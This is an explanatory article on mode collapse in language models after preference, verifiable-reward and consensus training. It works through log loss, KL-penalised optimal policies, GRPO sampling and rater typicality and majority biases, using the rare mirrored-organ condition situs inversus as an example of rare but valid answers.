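# Mode collapse and rare but valid cases in language models trained on preference or consensus rewards

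## Rare valid cases, mode collapse and the stages of training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict ordinary writing, then train it further on example answers and rewards until it answers questions usefully. The further training improves answers on average but also tends to make them more alike. Since 2022, researchers have argued about which part of the training makes answers more alike, and whether correct but unusual answers disappear along with the wrong ones. A *rare valid case* is a fact, reply or exception that is correct and documented but seldom occurs in the training data.

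### Three ways of being rare

Situs inversus is a condition in which a person's internal organs are mirrored, with the liver on the left and, usually, the heart pointing right. It is a convenient example because doctors have measured how common it is. In *Prevalence and cardiovascular phenotypes of dextrocardia and situs inversus among 277,396 adults*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 38 cases in the records of a Beijing health check-up programme, or 1.4 in 10,000 people. Earlier estimates range from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 6,500, so 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable round figure for calculations.

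"Rare" can mean different things even for this one condition. Sometimes a question has several valid answers and one of them comes up less often. In the Beijing records, 43 people had a heart that pointed right. Their other organs were also mirrored in 29 cases and not in the other 14. If someone asks how the abdominal organs lie in a person with such a heart, both answers are valid, and a model that gave the second in about one reply out of three would match its frequency in these records.

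Other facts have a single right answer but appear in very little text. The case report *Situs Inversus Totalis* credits the first description of the condition in humans to Fabricius, who reported a transposed liver and spleen in the 17th century. Few medical papers cover situs inversus together with diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. Another case report, *Challenges Associated With Diverticular Bleeding in an Elderly Female Patient*, describes a PubMed search for the two conditions that found seven papers.

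Some rare valid cases are exceptions to a rule. Appendicitis typically causes pain on the lower right. In a patient with situs inversus, the pain may be on the lower left, as *Incidental Detection of Situs Inversus Totalis During Preoperative Evaluation for Thyroid Cancer* points out. The common answer is wrong for this patient. Yet a system that placed every appendix on the right would misplace it in only one or two people in 10,000, and its average score would hardly change.

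These exceptions follow a consistent pattern. The review *Understanding laterality disorders and the left-right organizer* connects some cases to faulty cilia, the tiny hairs that clear mucus from the airways. About half of the people with one inherited cilia disorder also have organs out of their usual left-right order, often fully mirrored. So a file that records mirrored organs sometimes records chronic sinus trouble and damaged airways too, and one such file helps to predict the next. A rare valid case that fits a consistent pattern is a *coherent outlier*. If a clerk types "right" for "left" in a healthy person's file, the error is *noise*. The entry by itself looks just like a real case, but nothing else in the file fits it, and the clerk's next error will be unrelated.

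### What each stage of training scores

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. At each position in a document, the model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Its score is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.0001 gives 9.2. Nobody judges the model's output at this stage, because the text itself supplies the token used for scoring.

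Log loss has a property that bears directly on rare cases. Suppose that sentences of a certain form end in "left" 9,999 times in 10,000 and in "right" once, and that the model gives "left" the probability p. Its average loss is

−0.9999 log p − 0.0001 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.9999. Rounding p up to 1 would save almost nothing on the common sentences and would cost an unlimited amount on the exception. The best a base model can do is therefore to reproduce the frequencies in its data, rare endings included. (It would keep the same sliver of probability for a typing error that turned up equally often.)

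Such a model is awkward to use because it continues text rather than replying to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, the correct answer, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

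*Post-training* covers all further training of a base model, and Lambert sorts it into three methods: imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate models for its Olmo 3 family, so readers can see who or what did the scoring at each step (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The details below come from Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

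Imitation (also called supervised fine-tuning) again uses log loss, now on the words of a chosen answer to a question. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million examples, with most of the answers coming from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The developers then filtered the answers, for example by running test cases on computer code and removing incomplete reasoning. The model therefore learns to match the frequencies in the filtered answers. If these two models always place the appendix on the lower right, the exception has a frequency of zero in their answers, and log loss pushes the probability that the model gives it towards zero.

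*Preference training* uses comparisons between answers. In the original version, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then gives any new answer a number, its *reward*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Both methods score whole answers according to which ones a rater preferred, regardless of how often such answers occur in the world. A *KL penalty* usually limits how far the model moves from the *reference model*, the one from which reinforcement learning started.

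Preference labels need not come from people. To train Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers to 200,000 questions from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected answers from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. They assumed the large model's answers were better overall and did not have anyone compare each pair. Oddly, further imitation of the large model's reasoning made Olmo 3 Think worse, while training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers improved it.

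*Verifiable rewards* come from an automatic check. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Test cases check code, and small functions check whether a reply followed the instructions. Open-ended chat has no such check, so a judge model scores quality between 0 and 1. The language model produces a group of answers to each question, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the rest. A correct answer that never appears among the samples therefore gets no reward. Groups in which every answer received the same reward give no training signal, so Ettinger and colleagues discarded them. They also dropped the KL penalty at this stage to allow less restricted updates, which they say is common practice.

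All of this requires an answer key, a test or a judge, but *consensus rewards* need none of them. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Researchers also use this kind of majority voting to evaluate finished models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applies it to 16 answers per question. If majority voting is used as a reward instead, and 11 of 16 answers agree, those 11 each earn a point and the other five earn none, regardless of which group is right.

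### Mode collapse

The *mode* of a distribution is its most probable value, here the answer that a model gives most often. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p. For the people whose hearts point right, a model that matched the Beijing records would split its answers 29 to 14, which gives an entropy of 0.91 bits. If the split became 99 to 1, the entropy would fall to 0.08 bits. The mode would still be the same valid answer, but the model would give the other valid answer only 1% of the time.

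In *mode collapse*, a model's probability concentrates on one or a few answers when several are valid. Karouzos and colleagues mention *model collapse* as a separate process, in which models lose rare content when they train on text that other models wrote.

Mode collapse is easy to miss because a person who asks a question only once cannot see it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that it persists because post-training improves the answer a user sees first, while the missing variety shows only across many answers.

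### The 2022 debate

The term "mode collapse" came to language models from image generation. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to make pictures by trying to fool a second network, were known for producing the same few kinds of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) applied the term to odd behavior in text-davinci-002, a post-trained OpenAI model. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave a single token more than 99% probability.

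Janus ran a cleaner test by asking the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Other wordings of the prompt produced different favourites, and the top choice took anywhere from about 10% to 70% of the probability. Janus also tried raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it had moved far from the model's template. But the effect depended on the prompt. When Janus had the model imitate a Python interpreter printing a random number, the distribution was fairly flat.

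The post's title originally included the words "due to RLHF". Janus then learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had probably never gone through RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to OpenAI documentation that a commenter linked there, the model was trained to imitate answers written by people and model answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Reinforcement learning was therefore not directly responsible, but human raters still influenced the training, since their scores decided which model answers were used as examples. An OpenAI researcher told another commenter that those answers came from a mix of previously trained models, few if any of them base models. Some may have been RLHF models whose habits text-davinci-002 then copied, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell.

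*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the work, compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which unlike it had gone through RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model behind both. Janus had mostly used davinci for comparison, which was an older model and not their base. The RLHF model did not show the fixation on 97, and over four random-number prompts the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two. The proposed explanation was that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy near that of its reference model, whereas ordinary imitation has no such penalty. This argument is reasonable for the models of that time, but it does not apply to a recipe like Olmo 3's, which removes the penalty.

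The reply was also, by its own account, a small study. It covered a handful of prompts, and OpenAI's interface did not reveal the probability of every number. A later note added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had shown lower entropy after RLHF and worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence was a poorer match for how often it was right. One commenter raised what is probably the most serious objection, that next-token entropy can miss the similarity between whole answers. An earlier OpenAI model, trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, had steered every story towards a wedding party, and it could have done so even with many plausible choices at each word.

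Neither side could examine the models between training stages. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety stage by stage using Olmo 3's public intermediate models, and found that the stage where most of it disappeared varied with the training data.

Random numbers and stories, however, have no rare correct answers to lose, so a narrow range of outputs there is weak evidence about how a model handles facts. A model that tells the same story every time may still correctly place appendix pain on the lower left in a patient with mirrored organs, and one that writes varied prose may confidently place it on the lower right. Two questions remain. Does training on rewards lead models to treat rare valid cases as errors? And can a loss function, which depends only on examples and the probabilities the model gives them, distinguish a coherent outlier from noise?

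## Why maximising reward concentrates a model on few answers

### Log loss and expected reward

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain on the lower right of the abdomen. This information does not settle whether the cause is appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose that among training cases with exactly this description, the right answer is appendicitis 90% of the time and a kidney stone 10% of the time (invented figures). Let p be the probability that the model gives to appendicitis, and 1 − p the probability that it gives to a kidney stone.

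Log loss is again lowest when the model matches the frequencies, here at p = 0.9. Now replace log loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

a straight line that keeps rising until p reaches 1.

| Probability of "appendicitis" | Average log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
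| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.90 |

A model that gives each diagnosis as often as it occurs is right in 82% of cases, while one that always answers "appendicitis" is right in 90%. Reward training therefore teaches the model to stop answering "kidney stone", although that is the correct diagnosis for one patient in ten. This happens without any error by the raters or in the answer key.

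Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives log loss as a familiar example and contrasts it with the usual reward for correctness, which is not proper. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a decision model, makes the same point about a 1-or-0 reward, then subtracts the probability that the model gave to its answer from that reward. With this change, training follows a proper rule on average. The plain reward for correctness therefore concentrates a model on one answer when the prompt is ambiguous, but reinforcement learning with a different reward does not have to.

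*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how log loss differs from reward maximisation by rewriting it as a kind of reinforcement learning. In this version, the model samples a token and receives a reward only if it matches the one in the text. For the updates to equal those of log loss, the reward for a match has to be 1 divided by the token's probability. A correct token with a probability of 0.02 is sampled one time in 50 but receives a reward of 50, which cancels out its rarity. A flat reward of 1 does not make up for the low frequency.

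The argument about the two diagnoses applies only when the prompt leaves the case open. If the prompt says that a patient's organs are mirrored and the answer key correctly places appendix pain on the lower left, then "lower left" earns 1 and "lower right" earns 0. The best policy for that prompt puts all the probability on "lower left", however rare such patients are, and here that concentration is desirable. If one prompt in 10,000 is an exception like this, answering it correctly adds at most 0.0001 to the average reward, but a model that can tell the prompts apart loses no reward on the others by doing so.

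### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write π(y) for the probability of answer y, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model, r(y) for its reward and β for the weight of the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with the penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the KL divergence of the model from the reference. The best possible distribution is known exactly, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives it in a few lines. Define

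π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)].

The first term does not depend on π. The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when π = π*.

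Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

Suppose the reference model gives a common answer nine times as often as a rare one. If both receive the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 9:1 for every β. If the common answer scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.01, the exponential is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the odds become about 198,000:1. The table gives the odds of the common answer against the rare one.

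| β | Common answer scores 0.1 higher | Equal rewards | Rare answer scores 0.1 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 8.1 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 24 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 3.3 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 198,000 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 1 : 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 × 10⁴⁴ : 1 | 9 : 1 | 1 : 3.0 × 10⁴² |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this odds formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value even a small difference in reward puts nearly all the probability on one answer. Better optimisation would not help, because the target distribution is itself narrow. In the version published in 2026, they state that this holds regardless of the training algorithm.

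For unequal rewards, β acts as a switch. Two answers end up equally likely only when their difference in reward equals β times the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. With base odds of 9:1 and a rare answer that scores 0.1 higher, this happens at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. Below that value the rare answer dominates, and above it the common one does. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial problem with two good answers, one worth 0.75 and the other, less likely under the reference model, worth 1. The formula put the switch at a β of about 0.132, and the more likely answer did lead at 0.15 and trail at 0.10. (Their remedy, called MARA, adjusts the rewards of good answers so that they all come out equally likely.)

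GX-Chen and colleagues find that the two directions of the KL divergence lead to different optima, but both optima keep the reference model's odds between answers with equal rewards. The direction is commonly blamed because the usual penalty, which averages over the model's own answers, has a reputation for settling on a single peak, while the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's answers, is supposed to cover them all.

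When answers have equal reward, the objective preserves any existing imbalance between them, and only a difference in reward makes it worse. The 9:1 split was the same before training. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse when every high-reward answer has a high probability, and a 9:1 split falls short of that, but "designed to mode collapse" is a strong description of an objective that left the split unchanged.

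Their own experiment with a language model suggests that there is another cause as well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which had been more likely at the start. The formula cannot explain the runs that ended on 2, because when rewards are equal the optimal policy never reverses which answer is more likely. Those runs did not reach the optimum, so the result depends on the course of training as well as on the objective.

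### Rewards that are only right or wrong

Dymetman's paper deals with rewards that have only two values, as verifiable rewards usually do. Without a KL penalty, infinitely many policies maximise the expected reward. For example, a model that always gives one correct answer and a model that spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers both have an expected reward of 1.

A KL penalty breaks the tie. As its weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. In his example, a base model gives five answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. Those three add to 0.50, so the filtered model doubles the probability of each, including the least likely, to give 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

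Dymetman compares the filtered model with three others. One gives only the first answer. Another is close to the filtered model but wrong 7% of the time, and the last gives the third answer 88% of the time and is wrong 2% of the time. Putting his numbers into the formula for J gives these scores:

| Model | Probabilities of the five answers | Correct | KL divergence from base | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
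| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| One answer only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| Varied, some errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Narrow, fewer errors | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The filtered model scores best in both columns, so a training run that could reach it would keep all three correct answers. The ranking of the other models depends on β. At 0.1 the varied model beats both narrow ones, but at 0.01 it comes last. The two models that make errors swap ranks at a β of about 0.064, below which five percentage points of accuracy outweigh almost any loss of variety.

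This becomes a problem if the language model cannot reproduce the filtered model. A language model can produce a single memorised answer just by making the right token likely at each step. To reproduce the filtered model, it has to get the proportions right at every point where correct answers diverge and avoid every continuation that will turn out wrong. Dymetman cites earlier work showing that, for some simple checks, no model of the standard kind can do this exactly. The most accurate policies a model can reach then tend to be narrow, and a small β directs training towards them.

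He demonstrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the last digit equals the first. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The trained model chooses each digit using only the previous one, so it has no record of the first digit when it writes the last. At β = 0.5 it spreads its answers over about 19 sequences. At 0.2 it puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating a digit, and at 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. At both of these settings, the six correct sequences with a different middle digit have almost no probability, compared with about 49% in the filtered model.

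A model with the same handicap could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it would have been less accurate. The version that best covers the filtered model's answers, by one standard measure, is correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%. Collapse makes this model much more accurate, so many developers would accept it.

Dymetman describes his conclusion about small β as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. It is probably weaker for short factual questions than for long chains of reasoning, because a large language model can easily represent a 9:1 split between two short diagnoses or remember the first of three digits. But when Dymetman changed the setup so that the small model could represent the filtered model exactly, training at a small β still collapsed. The early gains from avoiding wrong answers were so steep that the model reached a narrow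 solution first. Starting from a model trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

### How the likelier answer pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the course of training when there is no penalty. They assume that each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, and that a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward minus the model's current average reward. When training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the logit of answer i rises at the rate p_i a_i, its probability times its advantage. The log odds between two answers therefore change at the rate

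p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Two correct answers have the same reward and so the same advantage, but the more likely one gains faster because its advantage is multiplied by a larger probability, p. Log loss cancels this factor by dividing by p, and Sinha and colleagues propose correcting the reward with a similar division.

Suppose a model gives a common correct answer with probability 0.45, a rare correct answer with probability 0.05 and a wrong answer with probability 0.50. The average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so their log odds grow at a rate of 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.2. Solving the equation from this starting point shows how far the gap widens:

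| Share of answers that are correct | Odds, common to rare | Probability of the rare answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9 : 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 25 : 1 | 3.5% |
| 99% | 80 : 1 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 250 : 1 | 0.4% |

The rare answer received full reward every time it appeared, but it still lost most of its probability. At the KL-penalised optimum, the odds would have stayed at 9:1.

The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because an answer with the average reward has an advantage of zero. If the model had started with no wrong answers, the odds would not have moved. The paper's abstract is worded less carefully, tying the change in log odds to the difference in reward and calling collapse inevitable regardless of entropy regularisation (a bonus for keeping answers varied). The theorem applies only while the objective is plain expected reward. Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes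 the objective, and with a KL penalty the best policy has the finite odds worked out earlier.

A model can also come to favour one answer because more paths lead to it, as an experiment on a grid shows. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. Sinha and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a widely used version of the group-based training described earlier, and added an entropy bonus. The model found both destinations early on but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost 100% of the time. For a language model, the equivalent would be an answer that many lines of reasoning lead to, as they often do for common answers.

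### Correct answers that training does not sample

The equations above use exact averages, but in practice a model learns from small groups of samples. An answer with a probability of 0.02 is missing from about 85% of groups of eight (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), and training cannot reinforce it in those groups.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains how GRPO without a KL penalty concentrates a model on the correct answers it already favours. All the correct answers in a group have the same advantage, so one that appears five times is reinforced five times as strongly as one that appears once. On average, the more likely answer therefore gains probability and appears more often in the next group. An answer whose probability has dropped to 0.002 is missing from 98% of groups of eight. The paper says that an answer whose probability is far below one over the group size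 "cannot recover", which is a little too strong, because the model could still sample it by chance.

They checked these steps on a small artificial problem with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability during training. The output that started with the highest probability came to dominate. When all outputs started out equally likely, one of the correct ones still came to dominate, and which one depended on which outputs happened to be sampled early. The same thing may have happened in the runs by GX-Chen and colleagues that settled on 2.

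Larger groups do not help at first. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model while missing a rare correct answer. If the model is right with probability μ and gives the rare correct answer with probability τ, a group of N samples does this with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare answer is absent. The other two subtract the groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong, which give no training signal. For τ = 0.02 and μ = 0.5, the result is 48% for groups of two, 84% for eight, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. It is lower at both ends because groups of two often produce no update and groups of 128 usually include the rare answer. Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. Medium-sized groups quickly raised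 the total probability of correct answers but concentrated it on the fewest answers.

An answer that was not sampled can still gain probability at first, because when training makes a wrong answer less likely, some of the freed probability can go to unsampled answers. But a correct answer that was sampled gains more, so the unsampled answer still becomes less likely relative to it.

The outcome is different if the rare answer is the only correct one, as with the patient whose mirrored organs are mentioned in the prompt. Suppose the model answers "lower left" 2% of the time. In 85% of groups of eight, all the answers are wrong and the model learns nothing from them. Most of the other groups contain one correct answer and seven wrong ones, which gives the correct answer a large advantage (about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average). With enough attempts, its probability climbs.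 The low starting probability only slows learning here, whereas it leads training to make a rare answer even less likely when a more popular answer is also correct.

All these calculations treat the answers to one prompt in isolation, so they leave out the effects of training on other prompts. In a real network, the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. Training on one patient with mirrored organs may therefore improve the model's answers about another, and training on thousands of ordinary patients may make those answers worse.

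### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

Under the formula for π*, every answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability, but that probability can be too small to matter. A KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a model avoids collapse. At odds of 198,000:1, someone who asked the question once a day would wait about 540 years on average to see the rare answer. During training, it would appear in about one in every 25,000 groups of eight answers.

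A strong penalty protects variety. To keep the rare answer at 5% or more when the common one scores 0.1 higher, β has to be at least 0.13. At that value, training still multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one that scores a full point lower by about 1,700, so in theory a model could keep the rare answer and still make few mistakes. In practice, developers often choose a β of 0.001 or drop the penalty, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Dymetman notes that some researchers consider the penalty too conservative for long reasoning.

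A penalty also preserves only what the reference model already has, and reinforcement learning usually starts from a model trained by imitation. If the imitation examples left out an exception and its probability fell to one in a million, the penalty keeps the probability near that level.

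## How preference data favours typical text and majority opinion

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives two equally rewarded answers the same relative odds as the reference model does. But preference training seldom gives equally good answers equal rewards, because the reward model learns from people's choices, and this data can favour the common answer before optimisation starts. Each rater may slightly prefer familiar text, or the raters may have no such preference but disagree, with more of them on one side.

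Reward models usually turn choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

If a and b have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The formula implies that the reward gap, r(a) − r(b), is the natural logarithm of the odds of preferring a. If people choose a 60% of the time, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If they choose it 80% of the time, the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

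### Typicality bias

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and that a statement seems truer when it is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring the same habits to their work. *Typicality bias* is their name for the tendency to prefer familiar text among answers of equal correctness. They model it as

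r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's actual quality and π_ref(y) is its probability under a base model, which stands in for familiarity. (They also include a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.) If α is zero, familiarity makes no difference to the reward.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, then checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would get the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time instead of 50%. Over all 28,283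 pairs, controlling for correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model also gives garbled text a low probability. Some of α may therefore be a fair reward for better writing.

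Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often the preferred answer had the higher probability under a base model. Across five base models, the share ranged from about 52% to 62%. These counts are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test because they did not control for correctness, and the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4 instead of people.

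### The sharpening exponent

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). With the biased reward in place of r(y), the typicality term becomes exp[(α/β) log π_ref(y)], which is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, and the new odds are the old odds raised to the power γ. If α equals β, then γ = 2, so odds of 9:1 become 81:1 and the rare answer's share falls from 10% to 1.2%.

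It is tempting to put the measured α into this formula. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the odds become 2.5 million to one. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both answers have n tokens, a gap between the whole answers is n times smaller per token, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(nβ). At β = 0.1 this makes an enormous difference:

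| Length of both answers | Exponent | Odds after training, starting from 9:1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 6.7 | 2.5 million : 1 |
| 10 tokens | 1.57 | 31 : 1 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 10 : 1 |

A smaller β raises the exponent. At β = 0.001, the exponent for 100-token answers would again be 6.7. The first row is also questionable because it applies an estimate from ordinary chat answers to single words. These numbers illustrate the effect and aren't predictions for any real model. Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a "fundamental and pervasive cause of mode collapse". Their measurements support "pervasive" better than "fundamental", since the size of the effect depends so heavily on answer length and β.

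The same model gives a rough estimate of when typicality could put a common wrong answer ahead of a rare correct one. If two one-token answers have reference odds of 9:1 and α = 0.57, the common answer gets a bonus of 0.57 × log 9, or about 1.25. If raters without the bias would choose the correct answer 95% of the time, its quality advantage is 2.94, so it stays ahead. It falls behind only if they would choose it less than about 78% of the time. Typicality bias should therefore do most harm where raters can barely tell which answer is right, as is common with obscure facts.

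### When raters disagree

Majority preference can push out an answer even if no rater has a bias towards familiar text. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer answer A, 20% prefer B, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. The reward model learns a gap of log 4. At the best policy, the odds of A against B are then

exp(log 4/β) = 4^(1/β).

With β = 1 this is 4:1, the same as the split among the raters. With β = 0.1 it is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for both RLHF and DPO, and put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. The calculation for closer splits looks like this:

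| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 to 49 | 1.04 : 1 | 1.5 : 1 | 55 : 1 |
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 : 1 | 58 : 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ : 1 |
| 80 to 20 | 4 : 1 | 1 million : 1 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ : 1 |

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this, because its single weight controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how varied its answers are. Their remedy, soft preference learning, gives each its own weight. The diagnosis is right in the sense that a different penalty would have a different optimum, but removing the penalty would make matters worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model maximising reward with no penalty would give only the majority's answer, even if preferences were split 51 to 49.

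Xiao and colleagues show that setting β to 1 preserves the raters' split only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the reference model favours A by 9:1, the trained model favours A by 36:1. If the reference model favours B by 9:1 instead, the odds of A to B become 4:9, and the trained model gives the majority's choice only 31% of the time. This happens even if the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly.

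When the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, the trained model hardly ever produces it, whatever share of raters liked it. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the near-total loss of a minority preference. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. This makes the finding hard to apply to factual claims, because two long answers can make the same claim and still have very different probabilities.

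Amplifying the majority is useful when raters disagree only because of random error. Slocum and colleagues mention a 37% disagreement rate among raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and say that much of it is probably random error. Suppose all raters hold the same view but each marks the wrong answer one time in five. The majority of five independent raters would then be right 94% of the time, so a model that follows the majority does better than one that copies the 80/20 split. But if the 20% have a consistent and valid reason for their choice, a model that follows the majority loses that choice. In both cases, the reward model is trained on the same four-to-one split for a pair of responses, so it learns the same difference in reward between them.

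Slocum and colleagues give a mathematical example of the second case. If 60% of preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates, training may make the model try classical geometry nearly every time, even on a problem that only coordinates will solve. At β = 0.1, the odds of it choosing classical geometry over coordinates are 58:1, as shown in the table.

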